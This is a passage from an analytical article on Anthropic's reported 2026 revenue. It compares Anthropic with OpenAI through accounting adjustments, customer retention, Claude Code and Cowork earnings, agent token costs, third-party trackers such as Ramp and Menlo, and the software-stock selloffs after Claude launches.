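The table applies both estimates to Anthropic's figures. It assumes that the providers' share of revenue stayed the same throughout 2026, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

| Measure | Anthropic as reported | Less 6% to 10% | Less 27% | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate, 6 April | $30 billion | $27–28 billion | $22 billion | $24–27.5 billion |
| Run rate, May | $47 billion | $42–44 billion | $34 billion | roughly $30 billion |
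| Run rate, end of September | $71 billion | $64–67 billion | $52 billion | roughly $50 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter | $11.6 billion | $10.4–10.9 billion | $8.5 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, first half | $16.3 billion | $14.7–15.3 billion | $11.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $17.0 billion | $15.3–15.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue, first nine months | $33.2 billion | $29.9–31.2 billion | $24.4 billion | $22.4 billion |

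In early April, which company was ahead could depend on the accounting method. Reducing Anthropic's figure by 10% leaves it above OpenAI's own March figure of $24 billion and about level with the estimated $27.5 billion for OpenAI on 6 April. Reducing it by Dresser's 27% puts Anthropic clearly behind.

By May, the choice of method no longer affected which company was ahead. Cloud providers would have had to keep 36% of all Anthropic's revenue to erase its lead over OpenAI's $30 billion, and according to the second-quarter accounts they could have kept 33% at most. Adding uncounted Azure sales to OpenAI's figure in the same proportion as in April would have raised it to about $40 billion, still below Anthropic's $47 billion.

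Using Dresser's percentage would change one later result, putting Anthropic slightly behind OpenAI in revenue for the first half of 2026, though ahead again after nine months. It would also make the two companies' run rates almost equal at the end of September.

Gross reporting could also explain much of the disputed $70 billion run rate that Axios reported for OpenAI that month. Raising OpenAI's $50 billion by the April proportion gives about $66 billion. However, that total would include billions of dollars of Azure sales from which OpenAI no longer received a share.

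## Which customers and products brought in the money

Most of Anthropic's growth came from businesses that were already customers a year earlier and now spend far more, which fits what the company says about enterprise adoption. The contributions of Claude Code and Cowork are much harder to check. Anthropic's last figure for Claude Code, from February 2026, was under a fifth of its run rate, and the company has given no revenue figure for Cowork.

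### The large customers

Anthropic counted its large customers by annualized spending in its funding announcements, but by what each customer paid over the previous twelve months in its S-1.

| Customers paying at least | Date | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Early 2024 | a dozen | Annualized |
| $1 million | 12 February 2026 | over 500 | Annualized |
| $1 million | April 2026 | over 1,000 | Annualized |
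| $1 million | 30 September 2026 | over 1,900 | Previous twelve months |
| $100,000 | End of 2023 | about 20 | Previous twelve months |
| $100,000 | 30 September 2025 | over 950 | Previous twelve months |
| $100,000 | 30 September 2026 | over 11,900 | Previous twelve months |
| $10 million | 30 September 2026 | about 250 | Previous twelve months |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's Series G announcement, and the April count comes from the Morningstar interview. Rijo quotes the September 2026 counts from the filing. The older $100,000 counts are in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a detailed reading of the S-1 by the Chinese technology site GeekPark.

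The filing's count of 1,900 isn't directly comparable with the earlier counts of 500 and 1,000, which were based on annualized spending. A customer that signed up in July and paid $100,000 a month would have been included on the annualized basis, at $1.2 million a year, but left out of the filing's count because it had paid only $300,000 by the end of September. The annualized count for September was therefore probably well above 1,900.

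According to Sacra, the 11,900 customers who spent more than $100,000 brought in $26.1 billion over twelve months, or 74% of revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest, averaging roughly $230 a year each, close to the $240 price of twelve months of Claude Pro.

Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). Those companies spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter, which optimists take to mean that it has plenty of room to grow.

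The number of customers spending more than $100,000 grew about 12.5-fold in a year, nearly as fast as revenue. Both new customers and existing customers whose spending passes $100,000 can enter the count, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from new customers.

### Nine times as much from the same customers

Net revenue retention can separate them. It takes the customers a company had a year ago and divides what they pay now by what they paid then. Customers who left count as zero, and customers who arrived since don't count at all. Here is an invented company with a retention of 900%:

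| Customer | A year ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $1,500,000 |
| B | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| C | $40,000 | $0 (left) |
| **Total for retention** | **$200,000** | **$1,800,000** |
| D (new) | | $1,000,000 |

The company's revenue has grown 14-fold, from $200,000 to $2.8 million, and its old customers supply 64% of it.

Anthropic reported retention of about 900% as of 30 September 2026, and its real split looks similar. It took in $1.382 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If all of those customers had come to pay nine times as much, they would have supplied $12.4 billion a year later, or 73% of third-quarter revenue. That is too high, because, as GeekPark points out, Anthropic leaves individual Pro and Max subscribers out of the calculation. Leaving out every subscription, at the 17% share they had in 2025, brings the old customers' part down to 61%. The true share is probably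 between the two. (The calculation assumes that Anthropic compares quarters, but comparing full years gives a similar result.)

In June PitchBook had estimated much lower retention, between 140% and 170%, and called 140% conservative. Even at 170%, old customers would have supplied only about 14% of third-quarter revenue, and nearly all the rest would have had to come from new ones.

Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, attributes the 900% retention to customers who started small and then spent more, which must be true of many of them. A bank that spent $20,000 on a trial and now spends $180,000 would have 900% retention without being a very large customer. The percentage also has to fall, because another ninefold increase would mean revenue of about $150 billion a quarter from the same customers.

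Retention doesn't show how usage changed inside those companies. Revenue from a firm grows ninefold if nine times as many employees use Claude, or if the same employees use nine times as many tokens. Anthropic has not published figures that would distinguish the two.

### Five customers and three clouds

Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none of them for more than 10%. Together they paid about $8.3 billion, an average of $1.7 billion each. Even if all five had paid nothing in the same months of 2025, they would account for at most 27% of the increase in revenue, so most of the growth came from other customers.

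Anthropic was also becoming less dependent on its five largest customers. According to Sacra, customers outside the top five supplied 79% of revenue in the third quarter, so the top five supplied 21%. If the top five were the same companies throughout, they must have supplied about 29% in the first half. They probably supplied a larger share in May, when Anthropic announced the $47 billion run rate, than they do now.

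Anthropic depends much more on its cloud partners than it did in 2023. According to GeekPark, the share of its revenue that came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's marketplaces rose from about 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, then levelled off at 48% in the first half of 2026. Lorica adds that they accounted for 58% of receivables, money Anthropic had billed but not yet collected.

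These sales must be separate from the top-five figure. No customer exceeded 10% of revenue, but the three cloud companies would average 16% each if Anthropic treated them as its customers for everything they resell. In the filing, Anthropic evidently counts the business that uses Claude as the customer, which is also how it justifies recording the whole payment as revenue.

The channel figures give a tighter limit on the cloud partners' cut than the second-quarter costs did. Anthropic spent $3.808 billion on sales and marketing in the first half, including the partners' fees, advertising, staff and the computing that free users consume. Even if the partners had received all of it, they would have kept 23% of Anthropic's revenue, less than the 27% that the OpenAI memo implied. Subtracting the full amount still leaves Anthropic with $12.5 billion for the half-year, just above OpenAI's $12.4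 billion. The estimate from Anthropic's side, 6% to 10% of revenue, now implies a cut of 13% to 21% on each cloud sale.

Few customers have promised to keep buying. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue it had not yet recorded, up from $10.8 billion in June. The September figure equals about ten weeks of sales at that month's run rate.

Anthropic may not want to keep all of its customers. Some outside experts told Fried that much of the 5% to 7% of revenue from rule-breaking customers came from distillation, which means querying a model a huge number of times to train another model on its answers. If so, competitors copying the product accounted for part of that revenue, which totaled up to $2.3 billion over nine months.

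### Businesses and consumers

The filing divides revenue by how customers pay, not by who they are:

| Period | Consumption | Subscriptions | Subscription share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.8 billion | $0.8 billion | 17% |
| First half of 2026 | $13.1 billion | $3.2 billion | 20% |
| First nine months of 2026 | $26.3 billion | $6.9 billion | 21% |

Subscriptions include the Pro and Max plans for individuals and the Team and Enterprise plans that companies buy, and Anthropic doesn't report the two groups separately. Individual subscribers must therefore bring in less than 21% of revenue, possibly much less. Some individuals also pay by the token, but they are unlikely to add much.

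A surge in consumer users, one of the explanations reporters gave in May, could account for only about a fifth of the growth even if consumers had bought every subscription. Still, subscription revenue grew slightly faster than consumption revenue.

Individuals may bring in more revenue than they pay themselves. According to GeekPark's account of the filing, developers and other professionals often start using Claude on their own and then persuade their employers to buy it. Their own subscriptions would count as consumer revenue, and the much larger contracts that followed as business revenue.

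### What Claude Code and Cowork earned

Claude Code's share of Anthropic's revenue was growing fast when the company last reported figures for it. In its September 2025 funding announcement, Anthropic put Claude Code's "yearly revenue" at more than $500 million, about 9% of the company's sales pace that quarter. On 12 February 2026, it put Claude Code's run rate at over $2.5 billion, more than double the level at the start of the year and 18% of the company's $14 billion run rate.

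In those first six weeks of 2026, Anthropic's total run rate rose by about $5 billion, and Claude Code accounted for at least a quarter of that, or $1.25 billion. Business subscriptions to Claude Code quadrupled, and enterprise use grew to over half of its revenue.

Anthropic gave no separate figure for Claude Code with the $47 billion. If Claude Code's run rate had kept doubling every six weeks, it would have reached about $11 billion by the middle of May, or 24% of the total. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, assumes a share of 20% to 25% in its projections for 2027. To account for most of the increase in Anthropic's run rate between February and May, Claude Code would have needed a run rate of about $19 billion, more than seven times its February level. That would have required much faster growth than Anthropic had ever reported for it.

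IBTimes UK's explanation, which credited Claude Code alone, is therefore very probably wrong. PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes told Morningstar that Claude Code was "the biggest catalyst", which is easier to defend. Coding as a whole must bring in more than Claude Code does, because other firms build programming tools on Claude and pay Anthropic through the API. When a company switches from one of those tools to Claude Code, some of the revenue only moves from Anthropic's API business to Claude Code.

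For Cowork there is only a statement in Anthropic's IPO filing that its adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point" (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Adoption could mean users, companies or hours of use, none of which is revenue. Claude Code became available as a research preview in February 2025 and had passed $500 million a year about seven months later. If Cowork had earned the same after seven months, in August 2026, it would have made up less than 1% of Anthropic's run rate. Even at several times that amount, it could still have been a small part of the $47 billion in May, when it was four months old.

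It will soon be even harder to tell what Cowork earns. In September Anthropic began merging it with the ordinary Claude app.

Lorica doubts that office work will grow the way coding has. When software gets cheaper to write, companies may write more of it, but an insurer has a limited number of claims to process. Cowork's revenue would be the most useful number for judging this.

### Why agents use so many tokens

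A chatbot answers a question in one step, while an agent works through dozens or hundreds. At each step, the software has to send the model the instructions, the files and the record of what the agent has done so far.

Take a chat with a question and an answer of 500 tokens each. At the prices of Claude Opus 4.8, it costs 1.5 cents. Now take an agent that starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, works for 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens of new material at each step. The total it reads is

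50 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 3.45 million tokens

At $5 per million tokens, the reading alone costs $17.25. Doubling the agent's steps to 100 multiplies the tokens it reads by 3.4, to 11.9 million.

Real bills are lower because Anthropic charges less for text the model has already read and stored, a discount known as prompt caching. Even if re-reading were free, having the agent read the 118,000 tokens once would cost 59 cents, about 40 times as much as the chat. Customers can also run several agents as a team, which uses roughly seven times as many tokens as a standard session, according to Anthropic documentation cited by FutureSearch.

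According to the filing, Claude Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code cost their employers under $75 a month on average in the third quarter. The top 5% of Enterprise users with Claude Code cost their employers about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month.

The filing compares the heaviest 5% of enterprise Claude Code users with the average enterprise user who hasn't adopted it. People are already misquoting this as a comparison of the two groups as a whole. FutureSearch, for example, writes that enterprise users who adopt Claude Code spend roughly 20 times more than those who don't. The ordinary difference is much smaller. *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Claude Code costs large companies about $13 per programmer per day. Over 21 working days that is $273, between three and four times the $75 average for users without Claude Code.

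Some months earlier, the daily cost was about $6, according to the same article. A company could therefore have doubled its payments to Anthropic without giving Claude Code to anyone new.

### Better models, wider use, higher prices or more computers

Epoch AI suggests that around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, Anthropic's coding agents became reliable enough for programmers to hand over whole tasks, which led companies to begin buying heavily. It compares this with ChatGPT, which raised OpenAI's revenue from at most tens of millions of dollars a year to an annualized $1 billion in 2023.

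Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed during 2025 and shot up in early 2026, which matches the timing of a shift to Claude Code. According to Bratton in *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models*, a great many businesses switched to it that winter, often at the expense of Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and the coding tool Cursor.

OpenAI's results are better evidence, and they suggest that growth followed whichever company had the better model for work. If businesses had just been getting used to AI, both companies should have benefited, but OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter while Anthropic's grew 144%. In the third quarter, when Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic's models had become less competitive in practical use, both companies' revenue grew by a little under 50%. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI earned a larger share of its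 revenue from consumers.

Lorica also reports that models Anthropic had released in the six months before September accounted for more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. This is consistent with this explanation, but it shows only that customers switch quickly to new models, not that they spend more when they do.

Wider use of the models' existing abilities clearly mattered too. Companies need more than a week after a model's release to go from a trial to thousands of users, and the retention figure suggests that a great many were still expanding. Epoch AI treats better models and wider adoption as separate sources of revenue, but says each new level of ability may start its own wave of adoption. The spring of 2026 looks like such a wave, since growth was fastest a few months after Opus 4.5 came out.

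Higher prices also contributed, mostly near the end. Willison wrote in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that by April, enterprise customers were paying the full API price for Claude Code and Cowork, after previously getting large discounts. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, cost about 1.4 times as much as its predecessor in practice because it split the same text into more tokens.

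Consumption made up about 80% of the $30 billion run rate in early April. If every customer who paid by consumption had switched to Opus 4.7 at once and carried on as before, the new model would have added $9.6 billion, more than half of the rise to $47 billion. The real effect must have been smaller, since many customers used other models or switched later. Prices also can't explain the earlier rise from $9 billion to $30 billion, which came before Opus 4.7 was released. Some customers were already complaining. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that in early June an early investor in Anthropic said companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude.

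A shortage of computing capacity held growth back. The filing says twice that demand exceeded what Anthropic could supply, as GeekPark notes, and Amodei said much the same in May. Spring demand was therefore probably higher than the $47 billion suggests, and some of the growth may have come from new capacity for customers who were already waiting.

The shortage is a poor explanation for the slowdown that followed, though. Anthropic's spending on compute rose by nearly 80% in the third quarter, to $9.9 billion, while revenue rose by 47%. Capacity for customers grew by less than 80%, because some of the money went on training and some on the high price of short-term contracts. But if a lack of computers had been the main limit on sales, such a large increase in spending should have raised revenue more.

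## What outside surveys, payment data and trackers show

Most outside data put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI among US businesses by the end of May 2026, but the date it took the lead ranges from early 2024 to May 2026, depending on the source. Each source covers a different part of the two companies' sales, and nearly all leave out people who pay for ChatGPT themselves.

### Payments through Ramp

Ramp sells corporate cards and bill-payment software. Every month its economists go through customers' receipts and invoices and count how many US businesses paid each AI company. A business counts if it paid any amount that month. Ramp says the sample has grown from about 50,000 firms in the spring to more than 85,000.

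In mid-May, Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Anthropic had taken the lead in April. Axios's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) and many others repeated the claim. The table also uses Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* (2025) and the latest monthly update, in Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
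|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 11.1% | 35.1% |
| April 2026, as first published | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| April 2026, revised method (by subtraction) | 38.5% | 39.6% |
| May 2026, revised method | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| September 2026 | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Ramp changed its method in June to capture more enterprise spending. Ramp Economics Lab's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) reported that Anthropic gained 2.5 percentage points in May and OpenAI lost 0.1. Subtracting those changes puts OpenAI ahead in April, so under the revised method Anthropic took the lead in May. The same release described Anthropic as "remaining the leader", which fits only the old figures. Сизов's *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, also says Anthropic took the lead in May.

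The size of the revision matters much more than the month's difference, because it moved OpenAI's April figure by about seven points, more than three times the lead Ramp had announced.

### Why payers are not spending

In May, the median firm that paid for AI spent $11.38 per employee, while the top 1% spent about $7,450. With 100 employees, a firm spending the median amount would pay $1,138 a month and one spending $7,450 per employee would pay $745,000, but Ramp's index counts each firm once. If the larger spender gave Anthropic a tenth of its budget and OpenAI the rest, then reversed the split, Anthropic would gain nearly $600,000 a month. The index wouldn't change, because the firm would still be paying both companies. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that 52% of customers using either company used both.

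Anthropic had only 4% more paying businesses than OpenAI in May, but its run rate was more than 50% higher. Heavy spending by a small share of customers could explain the difference. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the two companies' revenue. That estimate must cover only business spending, since consumers still supplied more than half of OpenAI's revenue in March.

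Ramp does measure spending in a smaller sample, made up of firms that connect their AI accounts to its token-tracking product. In the week ending 23 October, Anthropic received 60.5% of those firms' token spending, up from 51.3% four weeks earlier. OpenAI's share fell from 44.2% to 35.1% over the same period.

Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined total in the sample was 54% in late September and 63% in late October. Its share of their combined run rate was 59% and 62%, assuming OpenAI's run rate stayed at $50 billion through October, so the sample's split was roughly right.

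Ramp's data was much worse at measuring growth. Total token spending in the sample rose by 8.9% between those two weeks, so spending on Anthropic rose by about 28% and spending on OpenAI fell by about 14%. But Kharazian compared all of October with all of September and found growth of 0.5% for Anthropic and 2.1% for OpenAI. Anthropic's run rate rose by 14% that month, so a prediction based on Ramp's data could have been much too high or much too low.

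Ramp's data matched the companies' revenue better over a whole quarter. In August, according to Сизов, Kharazian said that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic among Ramp's customers, and third-quarter revenue later showed OpenAI growing slightly faster. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reported that spending by the heaviest spenders in Ramp's data peaked in July, which fits the smaller dollar increase in Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

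The index has several blind spots:

- **Who is in it.** Ramp describes its customers as faster-growing and more "tech-forward" than the average US business, and typically larger. Big companies that use another provider's cards and payment software are missing. It is therefore too strong to conclude that more than half of *all* businesses pay for AI, as FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) does on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.
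- **Cloud sales.** Ramp identifies AI purchases by the seller's name and the lines on the bill. A firm that buys Claude through Amazon gets its bill from Amazon, so Ramp may miss it. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the clouds.
- **Other use.** The index misses free tools, employees' personal accounts and AI built into other software.

The missing cloud sales probably make Anthropic look smaller than it is, while the tech-forward sample probably makes it look bigger. Dollar amounts would have helped show which effect is larger, but Ramp declined to give them to TechCrunch.

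### Surveys from investors

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, publishes widely quoted estimates of what enterprises spend on AI models. It is also an investor in Anthropic.

Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 32% of enterprise usage in mid-2025 and OpenAI had 25%, according to BigDATAwire. Menlo's December 2025 report, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), put Anthropic at 40% of spending, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. Its latest estimate, in *2026* (Menlo Ventures, 2026), is 55% for Anthropic, 31% for OpenAI and 9% for Google. Menlo has no estimate for May. These shares cover only what enterprises pay for models through an API. They exclude ChatGPT subscriptions, so Anthropic could lead in Menlo's estimates when OpenAI's total revenue was more than three times as large.

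According to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 US decision-makers between 8 and 26 September for the latest report. Together they control more than $4 billion of AI spending. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the average firm spent about 2.5 times what it had planned, while the median firm spent only 1.2 times. A few very heavy spenders pull the average up, so in a survey of this size the result can depend on which of them happen to take part.

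Menlo's share estimates aren't a fully independent check either. According to a footnote in its 2025 report, Menlo asked respondents what share of their AI workloads ran on each model, weighted the answers by firm size, and compared the results with publicly reported financials. If Menlo did the same in 2026, its estimates partly reflect the revenue figures they seem to confirm. Anthropic's S-1 had been public for a week when the 2026 report came out.

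Menlo estimates that enterprises were spending $176.8 billion on using AI by September. According to 岳, this is an annualized figure, but SaaStr presents it as what enterprises will spend during 2026. Press reports inflated Anthropic's 2025 sales through the same confusion between an annualized pace and a year's total.

Menlo attributes $122.7 billion of that amount to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together, which looks high. SemiAnalysis' *Tokenbudgeting* estimates that businesses supply at least 90% of Anthropic's revenue and 60% of OpenAI's. At the September run rates, those shares come to about $94 billion, which would leave $29 billion for Google. That is nearly as much as OpenAI's business sales, although Menlo puts Google's share of API spending at less than a third of OpenAI's. Menlo may be counting AI that Google sells as part of other products, or the full price of OpenAI models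 sold through Azure.

Menlo estimates that the AI labs' own coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex, grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Even if all of that had gone to Claude Code, it would have made up about a third of Anthropic's September run rate. Programming in general accounts for far more. In October, engineering teams were responsible for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

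Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, got the opposite result in its own survey of 100 executives at very large companies. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, January 2026) reported that OpenAI had about 56% of the companies' spending on models. It also reported that 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models in production, compared with 44% for Anthropic's.

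Both surveys may be biased, since each investor found the company it backs in the lead, but the two firms also asked different people. Andreessen Horowitz left out AI coding startups, which are some of Anthropic's heaviest customers, while Menlo's estimate included startups that build on the models. Wang and colleagues also cite a panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies, run by the data firm Yipit, in which about 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. The panel supports their adoption figures, but not their estimate of spending.

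### Surveys without a stake

Morning Consult surveyed 3,003 US business decision-makers on 21–24 July. Its report, *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), found that Microsoft Copilot was the most widely adopted AI product among large enterprises. Customers pay Microsoft for Copilot, so its popularity doesn't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI earned more.

VentureBeat surveys companies every month about the platforms they use to run AI agents. Marshall (2026) reported the August results from 169 organizations with at least 100 employees in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*. Of those that named a main platform, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic.

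The survey's results are very unstable, which weakens their apparently serious conflict with Anthropic's revenue lead. Microsoft led in April and May, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. Companies don't replace their main platform every month, and Marshall notes that the sample changed from one survey to the next. The question also doesn't measure spending. A company can spend millions on Claude Code while running its other agents on OpenAI's platform.

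### Logins and developer traffic

Okta makes software that employees use to log in to work applications. In an analysis of more than 20,000 organizations up to June 2026, Okta found that Anthropic passed OpenAI in enterprise accounts in March and in monthly users in April. These dates are close to the run-rate crossover in late March or early April, though partly by chance, because accounts and users aren't revenue. The analysis leaves out models that customers reach through cloud platforms, and API calls to Claude from a company's own software, which doesn't log in like an employee.

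OpenRouter is a service that sends developers' requests to whichever AI model they choose. According to Marshall, weekly spending on OpenAI's models through OpenRouter passed spending on Anthropic's in the week of 7 September 2026, for the first time since February 2024. Anthropic had therefore led on OpenRouter for about two and a half years, including most of 2024, when its total revenue was only $386 million. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, more than half of its usage comes from outside the United States, and large enterprises tend to buy elsewhere.

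### TickerTrends

TickerTrends, a data firm, tries to estimate each company's total run rate, including consumers. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic ARR达741亿美元，大幅领先OpenAI，但增速开始放缓* lists its estimates:

| Month of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January | $10.2 billion | $21.4 billion |
| April | $35.6 billion | |
| May | | $33.0 billion |
| June | $69.6 billion | |
| July | $74.1 billion | $41.3 billion |

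The July estimate for Anthropic is 14% above the $65 billion that the press reported for the end of that month. Anthropic's accounts suggest that the tracker was wrong and the press was right. The company took in $16.956 billion in the third quarter and ended September at a run rate of about $71 billion. If each month's sales were one twelfth of the run rate, August's sales must be whatever is left:

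| | If July's run rate was $74.1 billion | If it was $65 billion |
|---|---|---|
| July sales | $6.2 billion | $5.4 billion |
| September sales | $5.9 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Left for August | $4.9 billion | $5.6 billion |
| August's annual pace | $58 billion | $67 billion |

Anthropic's sales rise steadily with the reported figure, but with the tracker's figure they would have had to fall by more than a fifth in August and then almost completely recover in September.

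The tracker's estimates were also too high in the second quarter. If sales grew at a steady percentage rate between the April and June estimates, Anthropic would have taken in about $12.9 billion that quarter, 12% more than it recorded.

If OpenAI's growth was steady over the summer, TickerTrends' July estimate of $41.3 billion for the company was again about 14% too high. OpenAI's own figure of "over $40 billion" dates from August. The Financial Times, quoted by Willison, reported that OpenAI's run rate had risen 35% since the start of the quarter, which implies about $30 billion at the end of June and, with steady growth, around $36 billion at the end of July. The tracker's May estimate was also 10% above the roughly $30 billion that the press reported. Since TickerTrends seems to overestimate both companies by similar amounts, its estimates are a better guide to which company is ahead,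 and by what percentage, than to either company's actual revenue.

These estimates imply that Anthropic grew faster than OpenAI, by about 20% a month compared with about 11%. 华尔街见闻 wrongly concludes that OpenAI had the stronger growth because it compares total growth since each company's last published figure, which was 57.7% for Anthropic and 65.2% for OpenAI. Anthropic's last figure, $47 billion, was from May, while OpenAI's, $25 billion, was from the end of February, so OpenAI's growth covers a longer period.

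IPO Watch, a promotional newsletter, used the TickerTrends data to conclude that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in May. But TickerTrends' April estimate for Anthropic was already higher than its May estimate for OpenAI, so Anthropic was ahead by April unless OpenAI's revenue fell between those months.

### Could outsiders have seen the overtaking?

| Source | What it measures | When Anthropic took the lead |
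|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Developers' spending through one service | About February 2024 |
| Menlo Ventures | Enterprise use of models through an API | By mid-2025 |
| Okta | Organizations with accounts | March 2026 |
| TickerTrends | Estimated total run rate | By April 2026 |
| Ramp | US businesses paying anything | April 2026, or May by the revised method |
| Company and press figures | Total run rate | Late March or early April 2026 |

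Anthropic took the lead first among developers, then among businesses and finally in total revenue. If businesses already supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue and a little over 40% of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, OpenAI still led in business sales at that point, with about $9 billion a year to Anthropic's $7 billion. By early March, Anthropic led by about $15 billion to $10 billion, so it probably passed OpenAI in business sales in January or February, a month or two before it did in total revenue.

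Without company figures, an outsider in May could have seen that businesses were moving to Anthropic very quickly, but not that its total revenue had passed OpenAI's. The payment, login and survey data don't cover OpenAI's millions of consumer subscribers. TickerTrends tries to include them, but its estimates may depend on figures from the companies. Its January estimate for OpenAI, $21.4 billion, is the same as the run rate The Information reported for the end of 2025.

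Ramp's data are better evidence against the accusation that Anthropic invented its revenue. They come from Ramp customers' receipts and bills, which Anthropic doesn't control, and the share of those customers paying Anthropic roughly tripled between July 2025 and April 2026.

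## Claude's tools and the fall in software stocks

News about Anthropic's products drove down software shares several times between January and May 2026. There is little sign that software companies lost customers to Claude on a comparable scale, and their shares had recovered by October.

On 28 May, Semafor wrote that Anthropic's coding and finance tools were "a blow to software stocks". It did not say which products or companies it meant, when the stocks fell, or by how much. The remark concerns share prices, not sales. Semafor had covered the separate falls as they happened, so it was probably summing up its own earlier reports.

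### The falls from January to May

Software shares were already weak when Anthropic launched Cowork in January. They began 2026 trailing chip stocks by a record margin, according to Sherwood News, and the launch gave traders another reason to sell. Semafor's *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026) reported the first falls on 18 January.

**Legal and office work.** On Friday 30 January, Anthropic released 11 open-source plug-ins that fit Cowork to particular jobs, including a legal one that reviews contracts and sorts non-disclosure agreements, according to Goodman, in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. The crash came the following Tuesday, 3 February. The falls below come from Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) and, for the three legal publishers, from Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters,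 RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed*. (Neither outlet was a bystander. Thomson Reuters owns Reuters, and Morningstar's own shares fell that day.)

| Company or index | Fall on 3 February |
|---|---|
| LegalZoom, online legal services | 19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters, owner of the Westlaw legal database | 16% |
| RELX, legal and other professional data | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer, legal and other professional data | 13% |
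| FactSet, financial data | 10.5% |
| Morningstar, financial data | 9% |
| Microsoft | 2.9% |
| S&P 500, an index of large US companies | 0.84% |

The selling spread to advertising and video-game companies (Semafor, *Software stock slide worsens on AI fears*, 2026). According to Kahn's *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS* (2026), tech stocks lost $285 billion in market value in 24 hours, about 20 times Anthropic's annual run rate at the time. The episode was nicknamed the "SaaSpocalypse", after SaaS (software as a service), programs that customers rent over the web.

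Thomson Reuters later put its loss in the "initial selloff" at more than 30%, in a commentary for Fortune (2026), a figure that must cover more than one day. Killacky's one-person analysis of four legal stocks, *The Claude Crash and Its Lasting Impact*, found that only LegalZoom kept declining in the months after the crash, and that it had lost 34% by 6 May. LegalZoom sells self-service legal help, so its product was the easiest of the four for a general AI model to copy.

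**Financial data.** On Thursday 5 February, Anthropic released an update of Claude that could do analysis of company data and filings that might take a person days. Financial-service stocks fell, according to Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026). But FactSet and Morningstar had already dropped by about a tenth on Tuesday, two days before the update. Investors were already selling data companies on the general idea of such tools when this one came out. By 6 February an index of North American software shares was down more than 20% for the year, while the S&P 500 was flat, according to S&P Global.

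On 20 February Anthropic released a limited preview of Claude Code Security, which scans programs for weaknesses and suggests repairs. CrowdStrike closed almost 8% lower and Cloudflare a little over 8% lower, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. JFrog, which sells tools for managing the software that companies build and ship, lost nearly 25%. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler each fell around 11% on the next trading day, Monday 23 February. CrowdStrike therefore lost about 18% over the two sessions.

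Barclays analysts said the fall "seems incongruent", because they did not see the tool as a competitor to any company they covered, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026). CrowdStrike mainly watches computers for intruders, which is a different job from checking a program's code before release. Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* judged the market's reaction both accurate and overreaching. Software shares recovered somewhat at the end of February, after Anthropic formed partnerships with some of the companies it had seemed to threaten.

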